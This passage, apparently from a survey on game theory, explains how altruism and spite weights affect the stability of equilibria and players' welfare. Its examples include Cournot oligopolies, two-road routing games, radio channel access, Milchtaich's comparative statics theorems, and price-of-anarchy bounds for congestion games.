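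Changes to the objective other than altruism can also destabilize play. Radi and Gardini (2023), in *Ambiguity aversion as a route to randomness in a duopoly game*, study two selfish firms that choose the output with the best worst-case profit. The equilibrium loses stability when the firms can't rule out having more than one competitor. Best replies then lead to chaotic swings, whereas two fully informed firms would settle.

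### Firms that try to beat their rivals

Economists often model spiteful firms as maximizing relative profit. In *Free entry oligopoly, Cournot, Bertrand and relative profit maximization*, Satoh and Tanaka (2015) define a firm's relative profit as its own profit minus the average profit of the others, which corresponds to r = −1/(n − 1). They find that maximizing it leads to lower equilibrium prices than maximizing ordinary profit when firms sell differentiated goods. In the example above, where the goods are identical, the price falls to cost and no firm makes a profit.

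When firms best-reply simultaneously, maximizing relative profit raises Theocharis's stability limit by one firm. Three firms converge, four are on the boundary, and five diverge.

Other learning rules give a different picture. Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2012), in *Nonlinear dynamics in a Cournot duopoly with relative profit delegation*, study two firms whose managers receive bonuses based on their own firm's profit minus β times the rival's. The altruism weight is therefore r = −β. A positive β makes the managers compete, while a negative β makes them collude. In each round, a manager changes output by

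speed × current output × slope of the bonus.

Let m be the amount by which the highest possible price exceeds unit cost. Linearizing this rule at the equilibrium shows that the equilibrium becomes unstable when speed × m reaches 2, whatever the value of r. Spite makes the firms respond less to each other, as before, but it also raises their equilibrium output, which makes their steps larger, and the two effects cancel exactly.

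Managers' preferences affect how firms behave after stability is lost. Fanti and colleagues find that when managers collude or compete mildly, their firms' outputs end up moving together, even when the outputs are chaotic. When managers compete strongly, two identical firms can take a very long time to synchronize, or may never do so. Several long-run patterns can also coexist, and the starting point determines which one the firms follow. Fanti and colleagues say that these phenomena cannot occur when managers maximize only their own firm's profit. In their model, then, it is spite that makes learning more complicated.

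In *Dynamics of a Cournot duopoly game with bounded rationality*, Elsadany (2017) also finds chaos between two firms that maximize relative profit, in a model where each firm's costs include externalities. When the equilibrium loses stability, the firms can start to alternate between high and low output, or their outputs can begin to circle the equilibrium.

### Two identical roads

In the Cournot example, altruism changes both the equilibrium and its stability. An example with traffic on two identical roads separates these effects. Suppose many drivers choose between the roads every day, and the travel time on each road equals the number of drivers using it. Total travel time is lowest when half the drivers take each road, which is also the selfish equilibrium.

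One more driver on a road with load L delays each of the L drivers by one unit, so a driver with altruism weight r acts as if the delay on that road were (1 + r)L. Since this multiplies the perceived delay on both roads by the same factor, the even split remains the equilibrium and the best outcome for any r above −1.

The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, with a factor for each road that falls exponentially with that day's cost, at a rate set by the step size. If the share of drivers on one road is slightly above half, the next day's deviation is the current one multiplied by

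1 − step size × demand × (1 + r)/2,

where demand is the total number of drivers. Drivers overshoot by more than they correct when step size × demand × (1 + r) exceeds 4.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved this result for selfish players in *The route to chaos in routing games*. Up to the threshold, traffic converges to the even split from every starting point where both roads are in use. Above it, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which the busier road changes every day. The next table applies their formula to the modified costs, with step size × demand equal to 3.

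| r | Step size × demand × (1 + r) | Long-run share of drivers on the busier road | Average travel cost compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | Equal |
| 0 | 3 | 50% | Equal |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 78% | 30% higher |
| 1 | 6 | 93% | 74% higher |

Selfish drivers settle on the best outcome, while altruistic drivers with r = 0.5 crowd onto one road and then the other. Each altruist avoids yesterday's busy road partly to avoid slowing the people on it, but everyone else does the same, so the other road becomes crowded.

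When demand is higher, spite can help. If step size × demand is 5, selfish drivers alternate between an 86–14 split and its reverse, which makes their travel time 50% longer than necessary. Drivers with r below −0.2 settle on the even split. Spite makes them less eager to leave a crowded road, so fewer switch at once.

The price of anarchy doesn't show any of this. It equals 1 in all these cases because the only equilibrium is optimal. Average traffic doesn't show it either. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average load on each road converges to its equilibrium value even when daily traffic never settles.

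The problem does show up in regret. At r = 0.5, the average daily travel cost is 0.65 times demand, but it would be only 0.50 times demand for a driver who always took the same road. Material regret therefore stays at 0.15 times demand per day, and modified regret is 1.5 times as large. This is consistent with the no-regret guarantee discussed earlier, because that guarantee requires a step size suited to the number of rounds, and the step size here is fixed.

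If one road becomes congested faster than the other, the equilibrium split is uneven and play can become chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues prove that it always does once step size × demand is large enough. As long as costs are proportional to load, altruism again multiplies both roads' costs by 1 + r without changing the equilibrium. Drivers with r = 1 therefore reach the chaotic range at half the demand that selfish drivers do.

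In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022), drivers discount old travel costs, which changes these limits. For two identical roads, if drivers remember only yesterday's costs, the threshold falls from 4 to 2. When step size × demand is 3, selfish drivers with this one-day memory alternate forever, and traffic settles only if r is below −1/3. Forgetting makes the equilibrium easier to destabilize, but it can also simplify the resulting behaviour. In a simulation where 40% of drivers use the first road at equilibrium, enough forgetting replaced chaos with a two-day cycle.

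### A shared radio channel

Altruism can also affect stability without overshooting. *Stable Nash equilibria of medium access games under symmetric, socially altruistic behavior*, by Kesidis and colleagues, studies two users of a radio channel divided into short time slots. In each slot, the users transmit with probabilities p and q, and a message gets through only if the other user is silent. The first user therefore succeeds in p(1 − q) of the slots and the second in q(1 − p).

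The users pay for each successful message. Each has a preferred success rate at which one more message would be worth exactly its price. In the main example these rates are 8/15 and 1/15, and two pairs of probabilities achieve them:

| | Quiet equilibrium | Busy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First user transmits | 2/3 of slots | 4/5 of slots |
| Second user transmits | 1/5 of slots | 1/3 of slots |
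| Messages that get through | 8/15 and 1/15 | 8/15 and 1/15 |
| Slots in which messages collide | 2/15 | 4/15 |

Changing the level of altruism does not move either equilibrium, for the reason given in the previous section. Each user also gets the same payoff at both, so we only need to ask which equilibrium can survive a disturbance. The users learn by moving gradually towards the probability that is currently best for them.

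When one selfish user transmits more often, more of the other user's messages collide, so the other user has to transmit more often to keep its success rate. This causes more collisions for the first user, which then increases its own rate again. Near the quiet equilibrium, an initial increase of 0.01 leads the first user to add a further 0.005 after the other responds, so the escalation dies out. Near the busy equilibrium, the further increase is 0.02, and the users move away from the equilibrium.

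A user that cares only about the other's payoff tries to leave the other exactly as many free slots as it needs. If the other transmits more often, it needs fewer free slots to achieve the same success rate, so the altruist can transmit more too. This reverses the earlier figures. An increase of 0.01 now comes back as 0.02 near the quiet equilibrium and as 0.005 near the busy one, so only the busy equilibrium is stable.

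Kesidis and colleagues calculated what happens between pure altruism and pure selfishness by varying the weight on a user's own payoff from 0 to 1, with the rest of the weight on the other user's payoff.

| Weight on own payoff | Corresponding r | Quiet equilibrium | Busy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.58 | Below 0.72 | Stable | Unstable |
| 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.72 to 1.38 | Stable | Stable |
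| Below 0.42 | Above 1.38 | Unstable | Stable |

The switch is complete only when users care considerably more about each other than about themselves. With altruism, the quiet equilibrium stays stable for r up to 1, but the busy one also becomes stable once r reaches about 0.72. At r = 1, both equilibria are peaks of the total payoff because both give each user its preferred success rate.

However, these peaks are very flat in one direction. Linearizing the learning rule at r = 1 shows that small disturbances take about sixty times longer to die out at these peaks than at the quiet equilibrium under selfish play. An experimenter could easily mistake this slow recovery for instability.

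The busy equilibrium also takes 31% more transmissions to deliver the same messages. This waste doesn't affect payoffs in the example, because users pay only for messages that get through. If they also paid for the power used in each transmission, the equilibria could move with r.

After a large disturbance, two selfish users can end up transmitting all the time, and two users who care only about each other can stop transmitting altogether. No messages get through in either case. Kesidis and colleagues suggest preventing this by setting upper and lower limits on how often users transmit.

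They also suggest that altruism could steady a second game, in which two transmitters raise their power to overcome each other's interference, but no real transmitter could reach the equilibrium that altruism would stabilize. Selfish play is stable when a certain product of interference and required signal strength is below 1, while fully altruistic play needs it to be above 1. Solving their equations shows that the equilibrium powers are negative whenever the product is above 1.

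### Does a smaller step remove the effect?

Whether a smaller step helps depends on how players leave the equilibrium. The firms and drivers overshoot it and land further away on the other side each time. With a small enough step, they would stop short of it. The radio users drift away in one direction, and a smaller step only makes them drift more slowly. Kesidis and colleagues already assume extremely small steps in their calculation. Smaller steps wouldn't have kept the two gradient learners at the mixed equilibrium of the r = 0.5 prisoner's dilemma either.

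On the two roads, altruism has exactly the same effect as a larger step, so dividing the step size by 1 + r cancels it. A designer might cancel it without noticing by choosing weights on a driver's own cost and on the others' costs that add up to 1, as in the split-weight formula listed earlier. The modified cost then equals the selfish cost, so altruistic drivers learn exactly as selfish ones do.

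The same choice of formula can reverse the result for firms that use gradient steps. With weights that add up to 1, three firms converge if s is below (1 + r)/(2 + r). This limit is 0.47 at r = −0.1 and 0.52 at r = 0.1, so altruists can take slightly larger steps than spiteful firms. Without this rescaling, spiteful firms could take the larger steps. An experiment that compares altruistic and selfish gradient learners at a single step size may therefore be measuring the scale of their rewards. Best reply doesn't depend on that scale, so the instability of three altruistic firms under best reply comes from their preferences and from moving simultaneously.

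A safe step size can also be impractically small. Bielawski and colleagues point out that the step sizes known to guarantee convergence in congestion games shrink towards zero as the population grows. They add that people in experiments often respond strongly to differences in payoffs, so theorists can't assume that real drivers take small steps.

Shrinking the step size over time doesn't always help, according to Chotibut and colleagues. Suppose the step size after t rounds is 1/√t. With a fixed number of drivers, average regret eventually vanishes, but this can take a very long time when the worst possible traffic jam is large. If the number of drivers grows in proportion to √t, the product of step size and demand stays constant and traffic may never settle. Altruism reduces the number of drivers needed for this instability by a third at r = 0.5 and by half at r = 1.

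## When does more altruism leave everyone worse off?

The altruistic firms in the previous section would have earned more if they had reached their equilibrium. In other games, there is an equilibrium at which everyone earns less as players become more altruistic. The stag hunt has one in addition to the two equilibria discussed earlier. In this third equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 3/(4 + 4r), leaving the other indifferent.

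| r | Probability of hunting stag | Material payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 2.44 |

Learners don't stay at this equilibrium, though, because it is the boundary between the two basins of attraction. Raising r shifts that boundary, which makes players exactly on it worse off but makes the best outcome easier to reach.

### Why stability decides the direction

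Milchtaich proves that this pattern is general. Suppose all players in a symmetric game share the same r, and their equilibrium strategy changes continuously as r rises, never staying constant over any range of r. Everyone's material payoff then rises if the equilibrium is statically stable throughout, and falls if it is "definitely unstable" throughout.

In the test for static stability given at the start, two players switch one after the other from the equilibrium strategy y to a nearby strategy x. We call the sum of their gains in modified payoff the push from y to x. The push is negative for every nearby x at a statically stable equilibrium, and positive for every nearby x at a definitely unstable one. Many equilibria are neither, because the push is positive for some nearby x and negative for others.

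The proof for two players rests on a short calculation. Let A be the equilibrium strategy at altruism weight r and B the one at a higher weight s. Let M be the push from A to B in material payoffs, and F the difference between the total payoff at B and at A. A modified payoff is (1 − r) times a player's own payoff plus r times the total, so the push from A to B is (1 − r)M + rF at weight r and (1 − s)M + sF at weight s. Eliminating M gives

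(s − r)F = (1 − r) × (push at s) − (1 − s) × (push at r).

If A is stable at r, the push away from it is negative, and if B is stable at s, the push towards it is positive. When both hold, both terms on the right make F positive, so the total is higher at B. If both equilibria are definitely unstable, the signs reverse and the total is lower at B.

Players with weight r would lose on average by moving from A to B, while players with weight s would gain. They differ only in how much they value the total, so the total must be higher at B. When stability holds only near each equilibrium, this comparison works only for small changes in r. Milchtaich covers larger changes by following the equilibrium in small steps, so the equilibrium has to move continuously.

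### Two firms with two equilibria

Milchtaich's first example is a pair of firms with no production costs. They choose how much to sell at a price of [(Q + 0.4) ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2), where Q is their total output. The price falls steeply when output is low and levels off when output is high. For r near zero there are two equilibria, and solving his equations for three values of r gives:

| r | Low-output equilibrium: output per firm | Profit per firm | High-output equilibrium: output per firm | Profit per firm |
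|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.74 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.187 | 5.19 | 0.038 |

At the high-output equilibrium, raising altruism (r) from 0 to 0.01 cuts each firm's profit by a quarter, while the same amount of spite raises it by more than half.

Altruism makes a firm want to produce less in reply to any given output by its rival. At the low-output equilibrium, a firm's best reply rises by less than one unit when its rival produces one more, so altruism lowers both firms' output. At the high-output equilibrium, the best reply rises by more than one unit, so altruistic firms' best replies match only at an even higher output.

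Mutual spite therefore helps firms at the high-output equilibrium, but a small disturbance is enough to move them away from it. If both produce slightly less than this, each wants to cut back further and they move towards the low-output equilibrium, while if both produce slightly more, they keep expanding. Altruism raises the output above which they keep expanding, so the firms can produce more and still move back towards the low-output equilibrium.

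Spite reduces that room. At about r = −0.011 the two equilibria merge, and with more spite than that, no equilibrium exists and the firms expand without limit. As r rises toward 1/3, output at the bad equilibrium grows without limit, and above 1/3 only the good equilibrium remains.

### A public good with a tipping point

In a second example, a very large population contributes to a public good. A person who contributes x when the average contribution is y receives φ(y) − x. The function φ describes how much of the good the contributions produce, and its slope φ′ is above 1, so everyone would gain if everyone gave more.

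No individual can change the average, so altruists in this model consider the benefit per unit if a small, representative share of the population gave more. They are willing to contribute when rφ′(y) exceeds 1 − r, so an equilibrium with partial contribution requires φ′(y) = 1/r − 1.

Whether altruism raises contributions at this equilibrium depends on the shape of φ. Each extra unit contributed produces less than the one before if φ is concave, and more if φ is convex. The table uses φ(y) = 4y − y² for the concave case and φ(y) = 2y + y² for the convex one.

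| r | Concave: average contribution | Payoff | Convex: average contribution | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.81 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In the concave case, contributions above the equilibrium make further giving less worthwhile, so people cut back. The equilibrium is stable, and altruism raises payoffs.

In the convex case, the equilibrium is a tipping point. Contributions above it make further giving more worthwhile, so people go on to contribute everything, while contributions below it fall to nothing. When r rises from 0.22 to 0.30, the average contribution needed to set off full contribution falls from 0.77 to 0.17. More altruism lowers payoffs at the tipping point but makes full contribution, worth 2 to each person, much easier to reach.

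### Substitutes and complements

We can often tell which case applies without finding the equilibria. Two players' choices are substitutes if a player gains less from switching strategies when the other has made the same switch, and complements if the player gains more. With two actions, the choices are substitutes if the two payoffs for matching the other player add up to less than the two payoffs for not matching, and complements if they add up to more. In the opening prisoner's dilemma, matching gives 3 + 1 = 4 and not matching gives 5 + 0 = 5, so the choices are substitutes. In the stag hunt, the sums are 4 + 3 = 7 and 3 + 0 = 3, so the choices are complements.

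For substitutes, Milchtaich proves that more altruism never lowers the players' payoff at an equilibrium where both use the same strategy. This holds for any increase in r, however large, within the range above −1 and up to 1. For complements in a game with two actions, more altruism lowers the payoff or leaves it unchanged at an equilibrium where both players randomize.

A prisoner's dilemma can be of either type. Choices are complements when fear exceeds greed, as with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0. The random equilibrium appears at r = 1/4, where both players cooperate for certain and get 4 each. Its probability of cooperation then falls as r rises, until both defect and get 2 each at r = 2/3. As in the stag hunt, this equilibrium is only the boundary of the set of starting points that lead to mutual cooperation, and altruism enlarges that set.

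Hashidate finds the same dividing line. At the random equilibrium, a player's probability of cooperating changes with the other player's altruism a at the rate

(T − S) / [(1 + a)² × (greed − fear)].

Cooperation therefore rises with the other player's altruism when greed exceeds fear, and falls when fear exceeds greed.

If total revenue is a concave function of total output, altruism cannot lower the equilibrium profits of two identical firms, and mutual spite cannot raise them. Linear demand meets this condition, but the convex demand curve above doesn't, because revenue eventually shrinks towards zero as output grows.

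These results concern equilibria in which both players use the same strategy. Learners may not reach such an equilibrium. In the opening dilemma, for example, moderate altruism leaves one player exploiting the other.

In games with more actions, increasing altruism can also go from harmful to helpful. Milchtaich gives a four-action game in which the payoff at the random equilibrium falls as r increases to 0.584, then rises.

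### When learning leads to the worsening equilibrium

So far, altruism has lowered payoffs only at equilibria that learners tend to leave. That isn't always so, and games like rock-paper-scissors provide the exceptions. In Milchtaich's first version, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| b | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| c | −1 | 3 | 0 |

For r between −1 and 0.5, the only equilibrium uses all three actions. Raising r from 0 to 0.4 increases each player's payoff from 0.411 to 0.437. If every payoff changes sign, the equilibrium strategies stay the same, but the same increase in altruism lowers each player's payoff from −0.411 to −0.437.

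In games defined by a payoff table like this one, static stability is the same as evolutionary stability. In symbols, with g(a, b) for the payoff from using a against b, the users of y must do better than a small enough share ε of newcomers using any other strategy x:

g(y, εx + (1 − ε)y) > g(x, εx + (1 − ε)y).

For altruists, g stands for the modified payoff. Milchtaich also gives a version of the test in material payoffs. For r above zero, this version uses a selfish player whose opponent copies its strategy with probability r and otherwise plays y. If this player does better with y than with any other strategy close to y, then y is evolutionarily stable among altruists.

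The equilibrium of the first matrix is evolutionarily stable at every r in the range. Reversing the signs makes it definitely unstable.

Whether players would reach such an equilibrium depends on how they learn. Under the replicator dynamics, an action's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. An agent that trains against copies of itself using multiplicative weights with very small steps follows the same equation. In games of this type, play converges to the equilibrium from any starting mixture of all three actions if the equilibrium payoff is positive, and moves away from it if that payoff is negative.

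The replicator dynamics and static stability agree about the first matrix and its negative. They disagree about this one:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| b | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The equilibrium payoff here falls from 0.069 at r = 0 to 0.038 at r = 0.4. The payoff stays positive, so the replicator dynamics lead players to the equilibrium even though altruism lowers everyone's payoff there. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the equilibrium is neither statically stable nor definitely unstable. Milchtaich also gives a matrix where altruism raises payoffs at an equilibrium that the replicator dynamics move away from.

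The loss can be much larger. Milchtaich uses this version in a set of lecture slides:

| | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Paper | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Solving for the equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixture gives:

| r | Share playing rock | Material payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.12 |
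| 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 90% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.52 |

A player who plays paper against rock gains 1, but the other player loses 4, so mild altruists become reluctant to play paper. Rock becomes more common, and at r = 0.25 everyone plays it and every game is a tie worth 0. Above that value, altruists are willing to play scissors against rock, losing 1 so that the other player gains 4. Over time, each player takes both roles, so payoffs recover.

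For any r below 0.25, the replicator dynamics lead to the equilibrium in the table. A designer who raised r gradually from zero would therefore see results get worse at every step and might give up before reaching 0.35, where altruists start to do better than selfish players.

Whether such losses are likely depends on how strategies spread. *Comparative statics of games between relatives*, an earlier paper by Milchtaich, studies this question in animals, with r as the degree of relatedness (0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings). He argues that if no mutant strategy can invade a population, the strategy its members use must be evolutionarily stable in the modified game. Closer relatedness is then unlikely to hurt them. The argument doesn't apply to learners that follow the replicator dynamics, because they don't have to meet such a strict condition.

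### Players in different roles

The symmetric theorem has a weaker counterpart for players with different actions or payoffs. It concerns only the players' total payoff, so one player may lose while the total rises. The 2012 paper prints this counterpart with the signs reversed. The proof and a later formula in the same paper both imply that the total rises with r at statically stable equilibria and falls at definitely unstable ones. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) restates the theorem with the correct signs.

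For two players who each choose a number, the test for static stability has two parts. Each player's payoff must curve downwards in its own choice, and the product of the two curvatures must exceed the square of the average cross effect. A cross effect is how much one player's choice changes the slope of the other's payoff.

Milchtaich illustrates the difference from dynamic stability with two games that share an equilibrium at x = 0, y = 0. In both games, player 1 chooses x and receives −x² + 3xy. Player 2 chooses y and receives −y²/2 − xy in the first game and −y²/2 in the second.

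| | Product of curvatures | Square of average cross effect | Statically stable? | Small gradient steps | Alternating best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 2 | 1 | Yes | Converge | Spiral away |
| Second game | 2 | 2.25 | No | Converge | Converge |

In the first game, player 1's best reply is 1.5y and player 2's is −x. Starting from y = 1, player 1 chooses 1.5, player 2 chooses −1.5, player 1 chooses −2.25, and the choices keep growing in size. So static stability doesn't guarantee that players who take turns will reach the equilibrium. In the second game, both learning rules reach an equilibrium that isn't statically stable, so the theorem doesn't establish what altruism would do there. In games like these, static stability is sufficient but not necessary for convergence when players continuously follow the slopes of their own payoffs.

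The theorem is uninformative when players in different roles choose from a finite list of actions. Only strict equilibria are statically stable in such games, and a small change in r doesn't move them. A larger change can remove one and lead the players to a different outcome, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem also requires everyone to have the same r. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) derives separate conditions for populations that mix altruists with selfish players.

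### Contests and congestion

*Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) studies a setting where mutual altruism always helps. Two parties lobby for a prize worth 1, and a party that invests x against the other's y wins with probability x/(x + y). One of them will win however much they invest, so all the investment is wasted for the pair as a whole.

An altruist cares less about winning because the other party would otherwise get the prize, which has the same effect as shrinking the prize to 1 − r. If each unit of investment costs 1, each party invests (1 − r)/4 at equilibrium and nets (1 + r)/4 on average. Selfish parties therefore net 0.25 each and altruists with r = 0.5 net 0.375, while parties with r = −1 together spend the full value of the prize and net 0 on average.

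The result doesn't depend on this exact formula. Milchtaich and Zahojay show that if the total payoff is one term depending only on the first player's choice plus another depending only on the second's, every strict equilibrium is statically stable, even against large deviations. In a contest, the total is the prize minus both parties' costs, so it has this form even when the costs differ. The contest equilibrium is also dynamically stable, since players who continuously follow the slopes of their payoffs return to it after a small disturbance.

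The effect of altruism varies more among congestion games. Milchtaich proves that altruism never raises the total cost at equilibrium if players can divide their traffic among routes and delays grow linearly with load. The same is true in very large populations where no individual has a noticeable effect. In one example with three shippers, selfish players send a tenth of their goods by needlessly long routes, at a total cost of 9.69. As the degree of altruism, r, rises to 1/3, this share falls to zero and the cost falls to its minimum of 9.

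When delays are not linear, more altruism can either help or hurt in games with divisible traffic. The two firms with the convex demand curve are playing a congestion game of this kind, with the market as the shared resource.

Altruism can also do harm when each player has to send everything by one route. In another three-player example from Milchtaich's slides, everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium only once r reaches a threshold that depends on the delays. For one choice of delays, the threshold is 0.5 and the total cost at this equilibrium is 2.8 times the minimum. Selfish players would leave the long routes, but players with r = 0.5 have no reason to, because their concern for others cancels their gain from switching.

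## What does altruism do in traffic and other congestion games?

The three players stuck on long routes are playing a congestion game. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. A player's cost is the sum of the delays on their chosen resources, and the total cost is the sum of all players' costs. An atomic congestion game has a finite number of players, each of whom adds noticeably to congestion. A nonatomic game treats traffic as a continuous flow in which no single driver has a measurable effect.

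### Does play settle when some players care more than others?

If players switch to better choices one at a time, the process is sure to end when they all have the same r, but not when r differs between them. Hoefer and Skopalik give an example of the second case in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, with two identical roads, three selfish players and one player with r = 1. The delay on each road is 4 with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

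With two players on each road, everyone has a delay of 8 and the total is 32. The altruist can reduce the total to 31 by switching roads, which leaves three players with a delay of 9 and one with a delay of 4. But a selfish player on the busier road then moves to the other one, because this cuts its delay from 9 to 8. There are now two players on each road again, so the altruist wants to switch back, and the cycle never ends. Four selfish players would settle with two on each road, and four full altruists would settle with three on one road and one on the other.

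The altruist's first switch adds 1 to its own delay and cuts the others' total delay by 2, so the cycle occurs whenever its r is above 1/2. The cycle also depends on the unusual shape of the delays. The second user of a road adds 12 to the total delay and the third adds only 11, so an altruist prefers the busier road. This can't happen if delays are convex, meaning that each extra user raises the delay by at least as much as the one before. With convex delays, an equilibrium without randomization always exists if each player uses a single resource.

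Convex delays do not guarantee such an equilibrium when routes share roads. Hoefer and Skopalik construct networks of selfish players and full altruists in which all roads have linear delays except two with quadratic delays, and some of these networks have no such equilibrium. Deciding whether a given network has one is NP-hard, so a fast general method for doing so would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast solution.

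They prove a similar result for players who each use one resource but have different options. The proof adds a third road to the four-player example. The altruist can settle there because it adds 10 to the total, compared with 11 or 12 on the other two roads. Other players represent the variables of a logical formula. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, one of these players always wants the third road. The altruist would then add 24 to the total there, so it returns to the first two roads and the cycle starts again. The game therefore has an equilibrium only if the formula can be satisfied.

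Linear delays remove the problem entirely, even if every player has a different r. Suppose x players are already on a road where the delay is a times the number of users. A newcomer's own delay is a(x + 1), and it adds a to the delay of each of the others. Its modified cost of joining is therefore

a(x + 1) + r × ax = (1 + r) × [ax + a/(1 + r)].

Dividing a player's whole objective by 1 + r doesn't change its choices. The result is ax, which is the same for everyone, plus a/(1 + r), which varies by player but doesn't depend on what others do. The players therefore agree on how much worse a busier road is, and the game still has a potential despite their different fixed terms. With quadratic delays, the same calculation gives a selfish player x² + 2x + 1 and a full altruist 3x² + 3x + 1. No rescaling makes these differ only by a constant, so the players disagree on how much worse a busier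 road is.

With linear delays, then, players who make improving moves one at a time always stop eventually, although Hoefer and Skopalik note that the number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Players who all move at once can still overshoot, as the drivers on two identical roads did.

People may also care about some players more than others. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, by Vittorio Bilò, gives each player i a separate weight on the cost of each other player j. If i gives its own cost a weight of 1, sharing a road with j adds a × (1 + weight on j) to i's modified cost, where a is the cost each additional player adds for everyone on that road. When i and j give each other equal weight, this amount is the same for both. Adding it up over all pairs who share a road then gives the main part of a potential, so an equilibrium without randomization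 always exists.

Bilò shows that both conditions matter. One three-player game has no equilibrium because concern is not mutual. Another has none because one player gives its own cost no weight, even though no player's weight on another is above 1/9. One-sided concern is harmless if each player cares equally about all the others, because dividing by 1 + r then restores agreement.

### How bad can the outcome be?

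When delays are linear and all players have the same level of altruism r, the price of anarchy is exactly (5 + 4r)/(2 + r), so the worst equilibrium gets worse as r increases. The price of stability is (√3 + 1)/(√3 + r), so the best equilibrium improves.

| r | Worst equilibrium, relative to the lowest total cost | Best equilibrium, relative to the lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
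| 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.22 |
| 0.75 | 2.91 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

These are limits over all linear congestion games, and different games reach them at different values of r. Chen and colleagues give a three-player network that reaches the upper limit. Each player has a main road, with delay (1 + r) times its load, and a side road, with delay equal to its load. Each player chooses between a short route, which uses the player's own two roads, and a long route, which uses both of the other players' main roads and one of their side roads.

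At r = 0.5, the delay on a main road is 1.5 times its load. If everyone takes the short route, each player's cost is 2.5. If everyone takes the long route, each main road has two users and each player's cost is 7. A player who switches from the long route to its short route lowers its own cost by 0.5, to 6.5, but raises the other two players' combined cost by 1. A player with r = 0.5 is therefore indifferent, so everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium, with a total cost 2.8 times the lowest possible.

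Altruism also lowers the price of stability because it gives players a reason to stay at a good outcome. Chen and colleagues prove a simpler but weaker bound on the cost of the best equilibrium. The potential of the modified game, written as a cost, lies between (1 + r)/2 times the total cost and the total cost. Players who start at the best outcome and improve one at a time can only lower this potential, so they reach an equilibrium that costs at most 2/(1 + r) times the lowest total cost, or about 1.33 times when r = 0.5.

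When players care more about each other than about themselves (r above 1), the worst case gets worse faster. The bounds that Bilò reports from earlier work, converted to r, give a price of anarchy of 2 + r in this range.

### Why the limit also applies to learners

The upper limit comes from a method called smoothness, which Tim Roughgarden developed for selfish players and Chen and colleagues adapted to altruists. Let s be an equilibrium, s* an outcome with the lowest total cost, and C the total material cost. No player at s would gain in modified payoff by switching to its route in s*. Adding up these conditions over all players gives

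C(s) ≤ sum over players of [own cost after switching + r × change in the others' cost].

For linear delays, the sum on the right is at most

((5 + 4r)/3) × C(s*) + ((1 − r)/3) × C(s).

Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives C(s) ≤ (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) × C(s*).

The second inequality follows from comparing roads one at a time. Suppose a road with delay equal to its load has x users in s and y in s*. Then for all whole numbers x and y,

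((1 + r)x + 1)y + r(1 − x)x ≤ ((5 + 4r)/3)y² + ((1 − r)/3)x².

The two sides are equal when (x, y) is (2, 1) or (1, 1). These are the loads on the main and side roads in the three-player network, so that network reaches the limit.

The road-by-road inequality holds for every outcome s, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The proof uses equilibrium only to say that each player does at least as well as it would with one fixed alternative, its route in s*. A no-regret learner achieves that on average. The same argument therefore gives

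average total cost ≤ (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) × lowest total cost + 3/(2 + r) × (sum of the players' average modified regrets).

As modified regret approaches zero, average cost falls to within the limit for equilibria, even if play never settles. The same limit applies to coarse correlated equilibria. It doesn't cover the overshooting drivers on two identical roads, because their regret doesn't approach zero.

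### Games where altruism helps, and games where it doesn't matter

How altruism affects the worst case depends on how players' choices interact. The table gives the price of anarchy for four kinds of game when all players have the same r.

| Game | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each from a shared list, no randomization | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
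| Cost sharing with ten players | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, everyone chooses one resource from the same list, such as a machine to run a job on. The price of anarchy is 4/(3 + r), so altruism improves it. Full altruists switch whenever doing so lowers the total, so they stop only when no single switch can improve the outcome, and in these games that outcome is the best one. If players still use one resource each but have different options, the price of anarchy returns to (5 + 4r)/(2 + r), according to Bilò.

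The benefit also disappears when players randomize. Suppose ten players each pick one of ten identical machines at random. Chen and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium at every r from 0 to 1, with an expected total cost 1.9 times the minimum. As the numbers of players and machines grow, the ratio approaches 2. Smoothness bounds also cover randomized equilibria, so they can't prove the better limit for this class.

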